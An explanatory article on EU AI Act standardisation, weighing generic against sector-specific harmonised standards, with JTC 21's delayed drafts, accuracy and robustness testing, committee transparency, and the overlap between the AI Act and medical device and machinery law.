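# Should EU AI Act standards be generic or sector-specific?

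## What did the Commission ask AI Act standards to do?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies and other organisations that bring these systems to market. A provider must manage the system's risks and the quality of its data, build in logging, give users the information they need, make human oversight possible, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

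These duties are broad and are the same for software that reads X-rays and software that ranks job applicants. Technical standards are supposed to supply the engineering detail. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has asked for horizontal (generic) standards, which apply to AI systems in every sector. Many manufacturers of products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices or machinery, would rather have the AI requirements written into that law.

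### How EU product law uses standards

The Act follows the New Legislative Framework, a common template for EU product law that dates from 2008. The legislator writes "essential requirements", which describe what a product must achieve but mostly leave open how to achieve it. Standards bodies then work out the details. A standard they write at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard.

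For AI, the Commission turned to CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its electrotechnical counterpart). In June 2021 the two bodies set up a joint technical committee, JTC 21, to write AI standards. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft the standards.

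According to the European Commission's public FAQ on AI standards, once JTC 21 has finished a standard, the Commission checks whether it fits the Act. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The standard then carries a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Authorities can rebut the presumption, but the burden of proof is on them. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider who doesn't use one must show compliance without the presumption.

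Each harmonised standard has an annex that maps its clauses to articles of the law. The standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers, so if it covers half of an article, the presumption applies only to that half.

Standards can also affect who checks the product. Before sale, every high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law. The provider sometimes does this itself, but sometimes a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, has to take part. Some product laws let the manufacturer choose a procedure that relies on harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council's amendment to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets manufacturers keep that choice when the product contains a high-risk AI system. If the standard is missing, these manufacturers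 may need an outside audit.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. This applies if the system is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. An AI feature that only adds convenience or tunes performance does not serve a safety function just because it is part of a regulated machine.

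The other route to the high-risk class is Annex III, a list of uses that includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, hiring, law enforcement and credit scoring. This route applies whether or not a product law covers the system. Under conditions set by the Act, a provider can keep a system with a listed use out of the high-risk class by documenting that it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

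Annex I has two sections, and much of the sectoral dispute is about which one a law belongs in. The AI Act applies directly to products under Section A, alongside the product law. Section A includes the regulations on medical devices (MDR) and in vitro diagnostic devices (IVDR). Section B includes the laws on vehicles and civil aviation and, since July 2026, the one on machinery. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to Section B products: the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend the sectoral laws themselves. The European Parliament and Council expect the Section B laws to incorporate requirements that correspond to the Act's substantive requirements, Articles 8 to 15, "in due course".

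How specific the standards should be is a separate question from which law imposes the AI requirements. A maker of diagnostic software is directly subject to the AI Act, yet CEN and CENELEC could still write an AI standard only for diagnostic software. A machine maker now gets its AI requirements through machinery law, yet it may use the generic AI Act standards until machinery has AI standards of its own. Someone could consistently want sectoral law with generic standards, or the AI Act with sector-specific ones.

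### What the request contains

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, in request M/593, when the Act was still a proposal. The current request, M/613, is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025* (2025), which repealed the 2023 decision and aligned the request with the final law. M/613 covers ten areas. The table lists them with the articles they support and the matching JTC 21 documents, as recorded in July 2026 in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

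| Requested area | Article of the Act | Main JTC 21 document |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284, and prEN 18283 on bias |
| Record-keeping through logs | 12 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | prEN 18281, for computer vision only |
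| Robustness | 15(4) | None among the main drafts |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | 17 | EN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 |

The sheet may lack a robustness standard simply because it names only about half of JTC 21's 35 open projects. But an older sheet from Portail Qualité listed accuracy and robustness together as Part 2 of prEN 18229, and that number is now used for transparency. Technical documentation (Article 11) has no area of its own, and the Commission wants the other standards, especially quality management, to cover it.

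The key passage on whether standards should be generic or sector-specific is in the general requirements of Annex II to the request. The Commission starts from "the horizontal nature" of the Act but adds that the standards "may provide specifications that may concern certain specific sectors", which it calls vertical specifications. A parallel sentence allows standards for particular use cases, but only those in point 1 of Annex III, which covers biometrics. Both sentences permit such standards without requiring them, so JTC 21 could write nothing specific to hospitals or banks without breaching either.

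The European Commission concedes that standards cannot always consider each specific intended purpose. Where they do not, they must cover "at the minimum a range of technical solutions and options", from which the manufacturer chooses based on its own system's intended purpose. The standards shall "possibly" include guidance on how to choose.

So the Commission allowed for differences between sectors. It assumed that somebody would have to fit general methods to particular uses, and it gave that job to the provider by default. Whether this is reasonable depends a lot on the provider. A large device manufacturer with a regulatory department can probably choose a defensible testing method for a given scanner from a list of options. A twelve-person company selling recruitment software may need help making that choice.

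This passage is in some tension with another, in which the Commission asks for standards that contain, where applicable, objectively verifiable criteria and workable methods for assessing compliance. That is hard to reconcile with a text that must apply to every high-risk use. The draft standard on risk management shows one way to do it. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's entry for prEN 18228, providers must set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the draft specifies no acceptable risk levels. An auditor could verify that the criteria exist and that the provider applied them. Under this draft, the provider still decides whether a given error rate is tolerable in a given use.

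The general requirements single out human oversight and accuracy, for which "specific requirements for vertical specifications" follow in sections 2.5 and 2.6 of the annex. Section 2.6 defines accuracy as how well a system performs the task it was designed for, with statistical accuracy as just one possible measure. It requires the standards to establish, "where justified", tools and metrics specific to certain AI systems in view of their intended purpose. This is the closest the request comes to requiring specific standards, but "certain AI systems" need not mean a sector. A metric for computer vision, for example, is specific to a technique and could be used in both a car factory and a hospital.

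Section 2.5, on human oversight, is two sentences long. It requires the standards to set up specifications for human oversight that cover all elements of Article 14, and it doesn't mention vertical specifications. The pointer to them is most likely left over from an earlier text. The Commission meant the scope and technical content of the standards to stay as they were in 2023, but it revised the detailed requirements to follow the final Act, and in most of the ten areas they now do little more than cite the relevant article. JTC 21 has no instruction to write oversight rules for particular sectors, and it has not done so in its main draft. BSI, the British standards body, describes that draft as "not specific to any particular sector" in its entry *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*.

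The request also includes a binding requirement that AI standards be consistent with, and complement, existing and future sectoral standards for products covered by Annex I laws. The Commission reasons that the AI Act addresses different hazards from product law, so the two sets of standards should work together without conflicting. JTC 21's approach to combining generic and sectoral standards comes more from its own principles than from the request.

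### Missed deadlines and new dates

CEN and CENELEC are far behind schedule. Their first deadline was April 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline by the European Parliament's research service, last updated in October 2026. In September 2024 the two organisations warned the Commission of significant delays, and they then missed the deadline.

The replacement request set a deadline of 31 August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC also missed. The date was never realistic, because the Commission adopted the decision on 23 June, less than ten weeks earlier. The decision gave CEN and CENELEC two months to submit an updated work plan, so the plan was due about a week before the work itself, and it asked for progress reports every three months.

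On 30 September 2025, as part of emergency measures, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). An industry that wanted its own AI standard outside the request would therefore have had to wait. The boards acknowledged that some of the postponed proposals met real market needs.

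A larger package followed at a joint meeting on 14–16 October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out its contents:

- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then pass them to the working groups for final comments.
- Each draft would still go through the public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies and stakeholders comment and the national bodies vote.
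- After a positive enquiry, the formal vote that normally follows could fall away.
- Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version of the standard.

The target was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The last item on the list is a disadvantage for anyone with sectoral concerns. If a group of manufacturers discovers during the enquiry that a generic clause does not suit its products, and the draft passes anyway, the clause goes into the first edition and cannot be corrected until the second.

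EN 18286, on quality management systems, was published in July 2026 and is the one standard that has completed the process. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July and its citation in the Official Journal, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, to 14 October. A quality management system is the set of procedures by which a provider runs its development, documentation and monitoring. A new standard was needed because the European Commission found that the goals and definitions of the existing international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, did not match what the Act requires.

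CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as "not specific to any sector" and ties it to Article 17, which covers quality management. The standard is a rather weak test of the generic approach, because Article 17 concerns how an organisation works, and organisations in different industries can share procedures for version control or complaint handling fairly easily. Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the AI system itself, and as of late October 2026 none of them had a cited standard.

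Most of the drafts for those articles only reached public enquiry in 2026, and the comment periods differ by country:

- **prEN 18228, risk management.** SFS (2026), the Finnish standards body, took comments from 10 May to 9 July. DIN held its enquiry on the German and English version from 11 September to 11 November.
- **prEN 18229-1, logging.** The draft went to enquiry on 28 May 2026. That step had been due on 12 February 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026), so it came more than fifteen months late. A related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June, as Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported.
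- **prEN 18229-3, human oversight.** The German enquiry ran until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).
- **prEN 18282, cybersecurity.** The Lithuanian enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July, by the dates in LSD's *prEN 18282* (2026).

Portail Qualité listed the remaining drafts in the table as still under development in July: prEN 18229-2 (transparency), 18281 (computer vision), 18283 (bias), 18284 (datasets) and 18285 (conformity assessment). JTC 21 is also preparing prCEN/CLC/TR 18347, a guide to how these documents fit together. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the guide will be purely informative and give no presumption of conformity. In October the Parliament's research service still counted everything except EN 18286 as in development. With one of the enquiries on risk management closing only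 in mid-November, the full set is unlikely to appear by the end of the year.

Although the standards are formally voluntary, their delay helped persuade the European Parliament and Council to postpone the AI Act's binding high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Their stated reasons included the "delayed availability of standards", late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Without these, they reasoned, the obligations could not take effect properly and compliance costs would rise too far.

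The new dates leave less time than they seem to. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation. If the others take as long, a standard that CEN and CENELEC adopt in mid-2027 would give providers of Annex III systems only a couple of months to use its presumption of conformity before the rules apply to them. The request expires on 28 February 2027, and unless the Commission extends it, drafts unfinished by then would probably need a new request. Product manufacturers have until August 2028, but their standards are also due to come later. The legislator wants joint standards for products under both the AI Act and a sectoral law, and these are supposed to build on AI Act standards already cited in the Official Journal, of which there is so far only one.

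## Can the same standards work for every high-risk use?

By February 2024, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 had decided that generic ("horizontal") standards would come first and sectors would build on them. Its management presented the principles in conference slides titled *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024). Horizontal standards set the terminology, concepts, requirements and methods for meeting the Act. Sector ("vertical") standards follow the vocabulary and requirements of their sector's legislation and "only add sector or technology specifics". They may reference, integrate, adopt or adapt the horizontal standards.

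The slides don't define those four verbs. On an ordinary reading, a sectoral committee could refer to a generic clause, copy it, adopt the whole document, or change the clause. Changing a clause is hard to reconcile with only adding to it, because a committee that may adapt a generic testing requirement to its own products can presumably also weaken it.

### The case for generic standards

The same slides quote Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, who argued that a cross-cutting technology "can only be effectively regulated by horizontal rules". His argument is about law, so it does not by itself justify generic standards.

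One argument for generic standards is that many technical problems are the same whatever the system is for. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, a white paper from Sapienza University of Rome (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026), gives the example of reproducibility. An AI model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a laboratory that repeats a test can't expect identical results. The paper proposes that the laboratory fix the random seeds and software versions for a baseline measurement, then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the measured properties change. If every sector wrote its own version of this procedure, laboratories would need several sets of tools to do the same job.

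Coverage is probably a stronger reason for generic standards. Hiring, education and law enforcement are listed in Annex III, but they have no product-safety law and no established committee of engineers who write standards under one. Without generic standards, a provider of recruitment software might have no standard to follow, and so no presumption of conformity.

Generic standards also suit firms that sell into several sectors or don't know where their software will be used. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, including startups, large companies and public bodies, in sectors such as healthcare, finance and defence. It reports that firms in some sectors outside the high-risk rules plan to follow the standards anyway, because their customers may have to comply. A single set of standards helps these suppliers much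 more than it helps a firm that makes only one kind of medical device.

Kilian and colleagues found that in early 2025 most sectors had no established AI standards of their own for companies to use instead. The exceptions included a British standard for validating AI in healthcare and an international specification for AI in road vehicles. Aviation had a standard in preparation, and defence, which is mostly outside the Act, was developing its own. The interviewees also complained of double regulation, high annual costs, and having only about six months to implement standards when they needed at least twelve. The Digital Omnibus has since moved the deadlines. Kilian and co-author Ebel have an interest in the subject, since both work for CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems. Kilian runs the company and sits on the board of the German AI association.

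Finally, using the same standards would mean fewer documents to write and buy. The Commission's request has ten areas and Annex III has eight headings, so a separate standard for each combination would mean eighty documents, not counting any for products. One document per heading would mean only eight, so the saving depends on how sectors organise the work. Kilian and colleagues put the usual price of a standard at €100 to €300. At that price, JTC 21's roughly 35 documents would cost between €3,500 and €10,500, and a provider may need to read many of them just to learn which apply.

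In 2024, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, took a position close to JTC 21's in a policy brief that does not necessarily reflect the Commission's official view. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* recommends horizontal requirements "to the extent possible", complemented "when necessary" by requirements for particular sectors or types of system. The JRC expects a small number of standards to hold the core requirements and refer to other documents for detail. The brief gives no test for when a sectoral addition is necessary, and accuracy is a good requirement with which to examine that question.

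### Why one accuracy threshold would fail

Suppose a generic standard required at least 95% accuracy, where accuracy means the share of cases the system gets right. Suppose also that a hospital tested scan-reading software on 1,000 head scans, 20 of which showed a bleed. If the software missed all 20 bleeds but correctly cleared the other 980 scans, it would still pass with 98% accuracy.

A far more useful scan reader could get a lower score. If it caught 19 of the 20 bleeds and raised false alarms on 49 of the 980 other scans, it would be right on 950 of the 1,000 scans and only just pass. Raising the threshold to 97% would fail this reader and still pass the useless one. Bleeds are so rare here that overall accuracy mostly reflects how the software handles healthy scans. A sensible test would measure sensitivity (the share of bleeds it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy scans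 it clears) separately.

A CV filter that makes the wrong decision on 50 of 1,000 applicants is 95% accurate and passes. But if 40 of those errors fall on a group of 200 people, that group's error rate is 20%, against 1.25% for the other 800. Measuring sensitivity and specificity across all applicants could miss this difference. Somebody would first have to decide which groups to compare, and the provider would then have to calculate the error rate for each.

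Supporters of generic standards could reasonably reply that a standard can regulate how providers choose a metric and threshold without fixing either. The JRC accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wants a general layer of requirements that makes providers follow stated criteria when choosing them, show that their choices are appropriate, measure accuracy reliably and document the evidence. If those criteria covered rare conditions and differences between groups, neither company in the example could rely on its overall score.

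The JRC treats other requirements in much the same way. For logging, it suggests a minimum set of data points, such as timestamps and software versions, plus rules for planning what else to record. For human oversight, it wants rules for selecting and testing measures, since nobody can list the right ones for every system in advance.

Like the draft on risk management, this leaves the hardest decision with the provider. Two companies could follow such a standard and set limits of 5% and 15% for missed bleeds. With no agreed figure to compare those limits with, an assessor would have to judge each company's reasoning, which takes clinical knowledge as well as knowledge of AI. The CV filter may have no outside assessor, because the Act lets providers of recruitment systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

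The European Commission reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025 and later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the level of detail in the technical requirements was among the main problems. One criterion in the review was that a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard that mostly tells providers how to choose will meet that criterion only if its rules for choosing are quite strict.

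### How far robustness depends on context

Testing robustness requires deciding what to do to the system as well as what to measure. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) starts from the usual idea that a robust system keeps performing when its input changes a little, and shows how much that idea leaves unspecified.

They first ask "robustness of what", meaning which aspect of performance must stay stable. A video filter for children should let nothing harmful through, even if it also blocks many harmless videos. A shop may prefer a shoplifting detector that catches most thieves and raises some false alarms. They then ask "robustness to what", meaning which disturbances the system must withstand, such as deliberate attacks, noisy images or a different patient population.

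Tamponi and colleagues name three "contextual drivers" that decide which perturbations matter and how to test for them:

- **Use case.** This covers the domain, the task and the conditions of use. A system that reads CT scans may have to cope with different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses.
- **Data.** Images suffer from noise and blur, while text suffers from typos and changes of style, and each needs its own tests. The amount and quality of the training data matter as well.
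- **Model.** Some model types are more sensitive to changes in input than others. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, can improve accuracy but make some models easier to attack.

Their main illustration compares two published studies that used neural networks to detect disease in images. In one, researchers used a network to detect kidney cancer in tissue slides. They tested it with six kinds of adversarial attack, which are small changes to the input designed to cause errors, at three strengths each. In the other, researchers used a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. They trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American images as well, to see whether it still worked on a different population.

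The comparison shows that robustness tests can differ greatly between similar systems. It is weaker evidence for sector-specific standards, because both systems come from the same branch of healthcare, medical imaging. A standard for "AI in healthcare" would still leave the provider to decide whether to run attack tests, population tests or both. The choice of tests may also reflect the research teams' interests more than the systems' requirements, since a hospital buying the kidney cancer software would surely want to know how it performs on other patients. Both teams also compared one standard performance score before and after the perturbation, and a generic standard could prescribe that method.

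Tamponi and colleagues criticise the JRC for wanting standards that are both generic and prescriptive enough to guide specific uses, which they call "a hardly feasible ambition". This is a little unfair, because they say the JRC allows sectoral provisions only when "strictly necessary", while its actual condition is "when necessary", and it also asks for guidance on applying the standards in specific contexts. But they have a point about the documents that existed when they wrote. The international robustness series, ISO/IEC 24029, dealt only with neural networks, and the one part adopted in Europe was a general overview of assessment methods.

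### Adding sector profiles to generic standards

Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping generic standards as a top layer for principles and shared terms, with domain-specific standards below. Each domain would have a taxonomy of perturbations that lists their causes, the stage of development where they arise and ways to reduce them. The standards bodies would also run a repository of good practices, benchmarks and regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments), and providers could propose new methods for it.

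The repository would help because AI methods change faster than standards do. But it would have little legal value because, as the JRC points out, documents that contain only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. Someone would also need to check the contributions, since companies have an incentive to recommend tests that their own products pass.

Bisconti and Galisai argue that generic standards cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector, because a miss rate that is fine in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They conclude that generic standards should define families of tests and leave "hooks" where a sectoral profile can insert its own targets.

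A profile for clinical triage, for example, could set minimum sensitivity and specificity for stated ranges of the condition's prevalence. It could also require the system's confidence estimates to stay calibrated across demographic groups, so that in each group, about 70% of cases given a 70% probability have the condition. A rail profile could use the same tests with quite different limits. The software that flagged nothing in the invented hospital example would fail the triage profile's sensitivity minimum.

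This seems to be the best answer to the accuracy problem, though nobody has yet tried it under the Act. According to Bisconti and Galisai, assessors would have to understand evidence from both layers, and AI and sector authorities would need to cooperate closely, or each might assume that the other is checking a particular risk. Someone also has to write the profiles, and JTC 21 is already late with the generic standards.

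Germany's standards bodies planned for both generic and sector-specific standards before the Act was final. In 2022 DIN and DKE, its electrotechnical counterpart, published the second edition of their German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence, which identified 116 needs for standards under nine topics. Five topics were sectors: industrial automation, mobility, medicine, financial services, and energy and environment. The rest covered foundations, security, testing and certification, and sociotechnical systems. The roadmap's six main recommendations included both a horizontal certification programme for trustworthy AI and specifications for assessing medical systems that continue to learn. The roadmap lists what experts thought was missing, so it supports the view that sectors have needs of their own, but it does not show that generic standards would fail to meet them.

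### Who should decide

Critics also raise a different kind of objection to all of these designs. They argue that committees dominated by industry should not decide how large a gap in error rates between groups of job applicants is acceptable, which is partly a question about discrimination and fundamental rights.

The critics include Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying. Of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% academia and 9% civil society, according to *Big Tech’s influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an online summary of its report. Kilian and colleagues likewise describe standards committees as mostly influenced by large enterprises, often with US technology and consulting firms in the majority. The European Commission, however, cites a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics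 and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

These figures are hard to reconcile. JTC 21 has more than 300 experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory counted fewer than half of them, and the survey's "independents" may include consultants. Outsiders can't check, because there is no public list of members. Even the committee's internal platform shows only one affiliation for each expert, the national standards body that appointed them.

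Corporate Europe Observatory raised the lack of minutes and participant lists with the European Commission. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standardisation and part of CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct. Under that code, experts who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal other participants' identity or affiliation without consent.

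The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. The Court of Justice had ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission holds that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

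Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record for the European Commission's reply. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later, she still called on the Commission to make sure that the standards bodies' work on AI becomes more transparent. She cannot force the Commission to act, but it has also proposed a new regulation to replace the current one on European standardisation, as Adach (2026) reported in October in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

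Sectoral committees would probably not be more open than JTC 21. The same confidentiality rules apply throughout CEN and CENELEC, so they would also cover a committee for hospital AI. JTC 21 has also taken the extra step of setting up a task group on inclusiveness in January 2023, which the European Trade Union Confederation now leads, and an association for small businesses chairs its working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

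Splitting the work between sectors would also strain the groups that represent the public. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. The EU gives it about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and it would have to staff each additional committee from that money. But sectoral committees could bring in people who know the setting, such as clinicians, and JTC 21 itself was looking for health and energy experts in 2024. Such expertise would help a committee set a sensible limit for missed bleeds, but would help less with recruitment, where the dispute is about fairness.

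More specific standards would strengthen the objection. With a generic standard, the company that sells the CV filter decides what gap between groups it can justify, and the authorities can challenge that decision later. If a hiring profile set a maximum gap, a private committee would make that decision for the whole market, and filters that met the profile would gain a presumption of conformity once the Commission cited it. The Commission, the Parliament and member states can all object to a standard, but they would be reviewing a figure the committee had already chosen.

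Public authorities could instead set such limits and leave the test methods to the committees. One possible instrument is the "common specifications" that the Act lets the Commission adopt, under certain conditions, when harmonised standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use them, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

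## Do medical devices and machinery face duplicate AI rules?

A medical device goes through only one approval procedure, though the AI Act and medical device law overlap in other ways that add time and expense. Manufacturers who want the AI requirements moved into their own sectoral law nonetheless complain of "double conformity assessment", which taken literally means two approval procedures. The phrase appears in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a press release from a trade association for the digital industry.

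### One approval procedure for a scan reader

The MDR sorts medical devices into classes by risk, and the class decides whether the AI Act treats AI software as high-risk. MDCG (2025), the Medical Device Coordination Group of member state representatives, explained the link in non-binding joint guidance with the AI Board, a similar group for the AI Act. AI software in class IIa, IIb or III needs assessment by a notified body and is therefore high-risk. Most class I software needs no such assessment, so it is not high-risk, and neither is software that a hospital develops for its own use under the MDR's conditions. The guidance puts most AI devices in class IIa or above, and software that looks for bleeds on head scans would very likely be one of them.

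The maker applies to a notified body, which audits the maker's quality management system and reviews the technical documentation. Article 43(3) of the AI Act adds the AI requirements to this assessment, so the body also checks the training data, the logs and the arrangements for human oversight. If the device has a use listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, the maker still follows only the MDR procedure.

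The European Parliament and Council reworded Article 43(3) of the AI Act in July 2026, so the notified body's extra tasks now expressly include the AI quality management system. In practice this changes little, since the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) had already told manufacturers to expect it.

As part of the added checks, a notified body may demand the training, validation and testing datasets, according to *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices. For the scan reader, these would be patients' head scans. The notified body may also run its own tests if the documentation leaves doubts. Team-NB worries that sharing the datasets securely and in line with data protection law could be too demanding for both manufacturers and notified bodies.

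But the notified body may not study every device this closely. For classes IIa and IIb, the MDR lets it review the documentation of only representative devices before it issues a certificate, and MDCG confirmed that the same sampling rules apply to AI devices. A company with five similar scan readers might have only one full file reviewed at that stage.

Three provisions let the maker merge the paperwork:

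- **Documents and tests.** Under Article 8(2), the maker can put the AI test results and documentation into the files that the MDR already requires.
- **Risk management.** Article 9(10) allows a combined process. The maker could add "misses more bleeds in older patients" to its existing list of hazards.
- **Quality management.** Article 17(3) lets the maker add the AI procedures, for example on data labelling, to its existing quality system.

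The three save the maker from keeping two sets of files, but the maker must still meet every requirement of both laws.

### What the two laws duplicate

Both laws require risk management throughout the product's life, a quality management system, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. They also require much of the same evidence. The MDR requires clinical data that represent the intended patients, and Article 10 of the AI Act requires representative datasets. One well-designed study could serve both purposes, but the manufacturer would have to explain it in each law's terms.

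The MDR can require a new assessment after a "significant change" to a device, while the AI Act uses the term "substantial modification". Team-NB points out that the MDR term has no formal legal definition and has led to disputes. MDCG treats the AI Act term as a separate concept and leaves its application to devices for later guidance. If the maker retrains the scan reader on new images, it may therefore have to work out separately under each law whether the update needs approval. MDCG says changes need no new assessment under either law if the maker planned them in advance and the notified body assessed them the first time.

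The industry association MedTech Europe goes further, arguing that the AI Act adds complexity but "does not raise the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the other two accounts. MDCG notes that the MDR and IVDR do not explicitly address risks specific to AI, and that the Act adds requirements such as automatic logging and checks on fundamental rights. Team-NB considers the existing requirements demanding but still says that the Act "adds substantial requirements". Its members earn money from assessments, so they have some interest in saying so, but they have also assessed AI devices for years and expect the administration to be a bigger challenge than the new requirements.

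Team-NB cites incident reporting as an example of administrative duplication. It wants the AI reports to go through the existing medical channels, or at least wants the databases to share their contents. The overlap is probably smaller than its paper suggests, because Article 73(10) of the Act limits AI incident reports on medical devices to breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the scan reader misses a bleed and a patient dies, the maker reports the death only under the MDR.

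Notified bodies face a clearer case of duplication, because a body already designated under the MDR needs a second designation under the AI Act. The second designation depends on national laws and authorities, and in April 2025 Team-NB warned that some member states were not ready. It had hoped that authorities would extend existing MDR designations for software to cover AI. By October it was telling the Commission that a shortage of notified bodies could "massively hinder" AI regulation (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*).

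This fear has a precedent. When the MDR and IVDR took effect, few notified bodies were designated, and the European Commission acknowledges that this created bottlenecks. It now counts 51 bodies under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR. BVMed's *Simplification* (2025), a position paper from the German medical technology industry, asked for at least 24 more months before the AI rules applied to devices, and the Digital Omnibus gave the industry 12 months.

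The omnibus also made a second designation easier to get. A body can apply under both laws with one application and one assessment, but only where the sectoral law provides for this. A single AI Act designation then covers every Section A law under which the body is already designated.

Existing notified bodies that meet certain requirements may assess AI devices in the meantime, but must apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, describe this as a temporary power lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would mean it ends about six months before the high-risk rules apply to products. The article sets a deadline only for the application and does not specify what happens to a body whose application is still pending in August 2028.

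An AI Act designation uses codes to specify what the body may assess. Product codes correspond to the laws in Section A, and technology codes cover categories such as text, images or generative AI. Biometric systems have their own codes. To assess the scan reader, a body would presumably need AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0204, for systems that process images and video. The European Parliament and Council call the product codes "vertical" and the technology codes "horizontal". They want assessors who know both the sector and the technology, much like the combination Bisconti and Galisai propose for the standards.

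### The 2026 negotiations

MedTech Europe wanted a single route to compliance, with the AI requirements for medical technology written into the MDR and IVDR. It lobbied for this with DIGITALEUROPE and COCIR, another industry association. DIGITALEUROPE also led a joint letter from more than 50 EU and national associations. Moving machinery to Section B was one of the industry's main proposals.

MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) gives the industry's account of the negotiations. The Commission's omnibus proposal of November 2025 kept the AI Act directly applicable to products and delayed the high-risk rules. Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements fully into sectoral law. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted medical devices to remain under both laws. The three institutions failed to reach a deal on 28 April 2026 but agreed on one in the night of 6 to 7 May.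 The deal moved the AI requirements for machinery into sectoral law but kept medical devices under both laws. MedTech Europe attributes the difference to sustained pressure from Germany on behalf of industrial AI. If that is right, the difference results more from bargaining than from any finding that machinery law handles AI better.

IPN's *TEAM-NB & NBCG-Med*, a summary by a Portuguese technology institute, reports different joint recommendations from Team-NB and the notified bodies' coordination group for medical devices. The notified bodies wanted to keep the New Legislative Framework as the basis for applying the AI Act, and to use existing structures to avoid repeating assessments or waiting for a designation. They warned that simplification should not compromise safety. They too have a stake in the outcome, and they asked for measures to keep notified bodies economically sustainable.

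Unlike some other notified bodies, the Norwegian company DNV saw stronger harmonisation between the AI Act and the MDR as a "real opportunity" to streamline assessments, it told the trade publication Medical Device Network. But it too described capacity as already stretched.

When the deal was reached, DIGITALEUROPE announced that the machinery change would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicate compliance costs in the first year. This industry figure should be treated with caution. A footnote in the press release attributes it to the interview study by Kilian and colleagues, but gives no page number or calculation. Interviews across several sectors are not an obvious source for a typical machine maker's compliance costs, and even less so for how much of those costs is duplicated.

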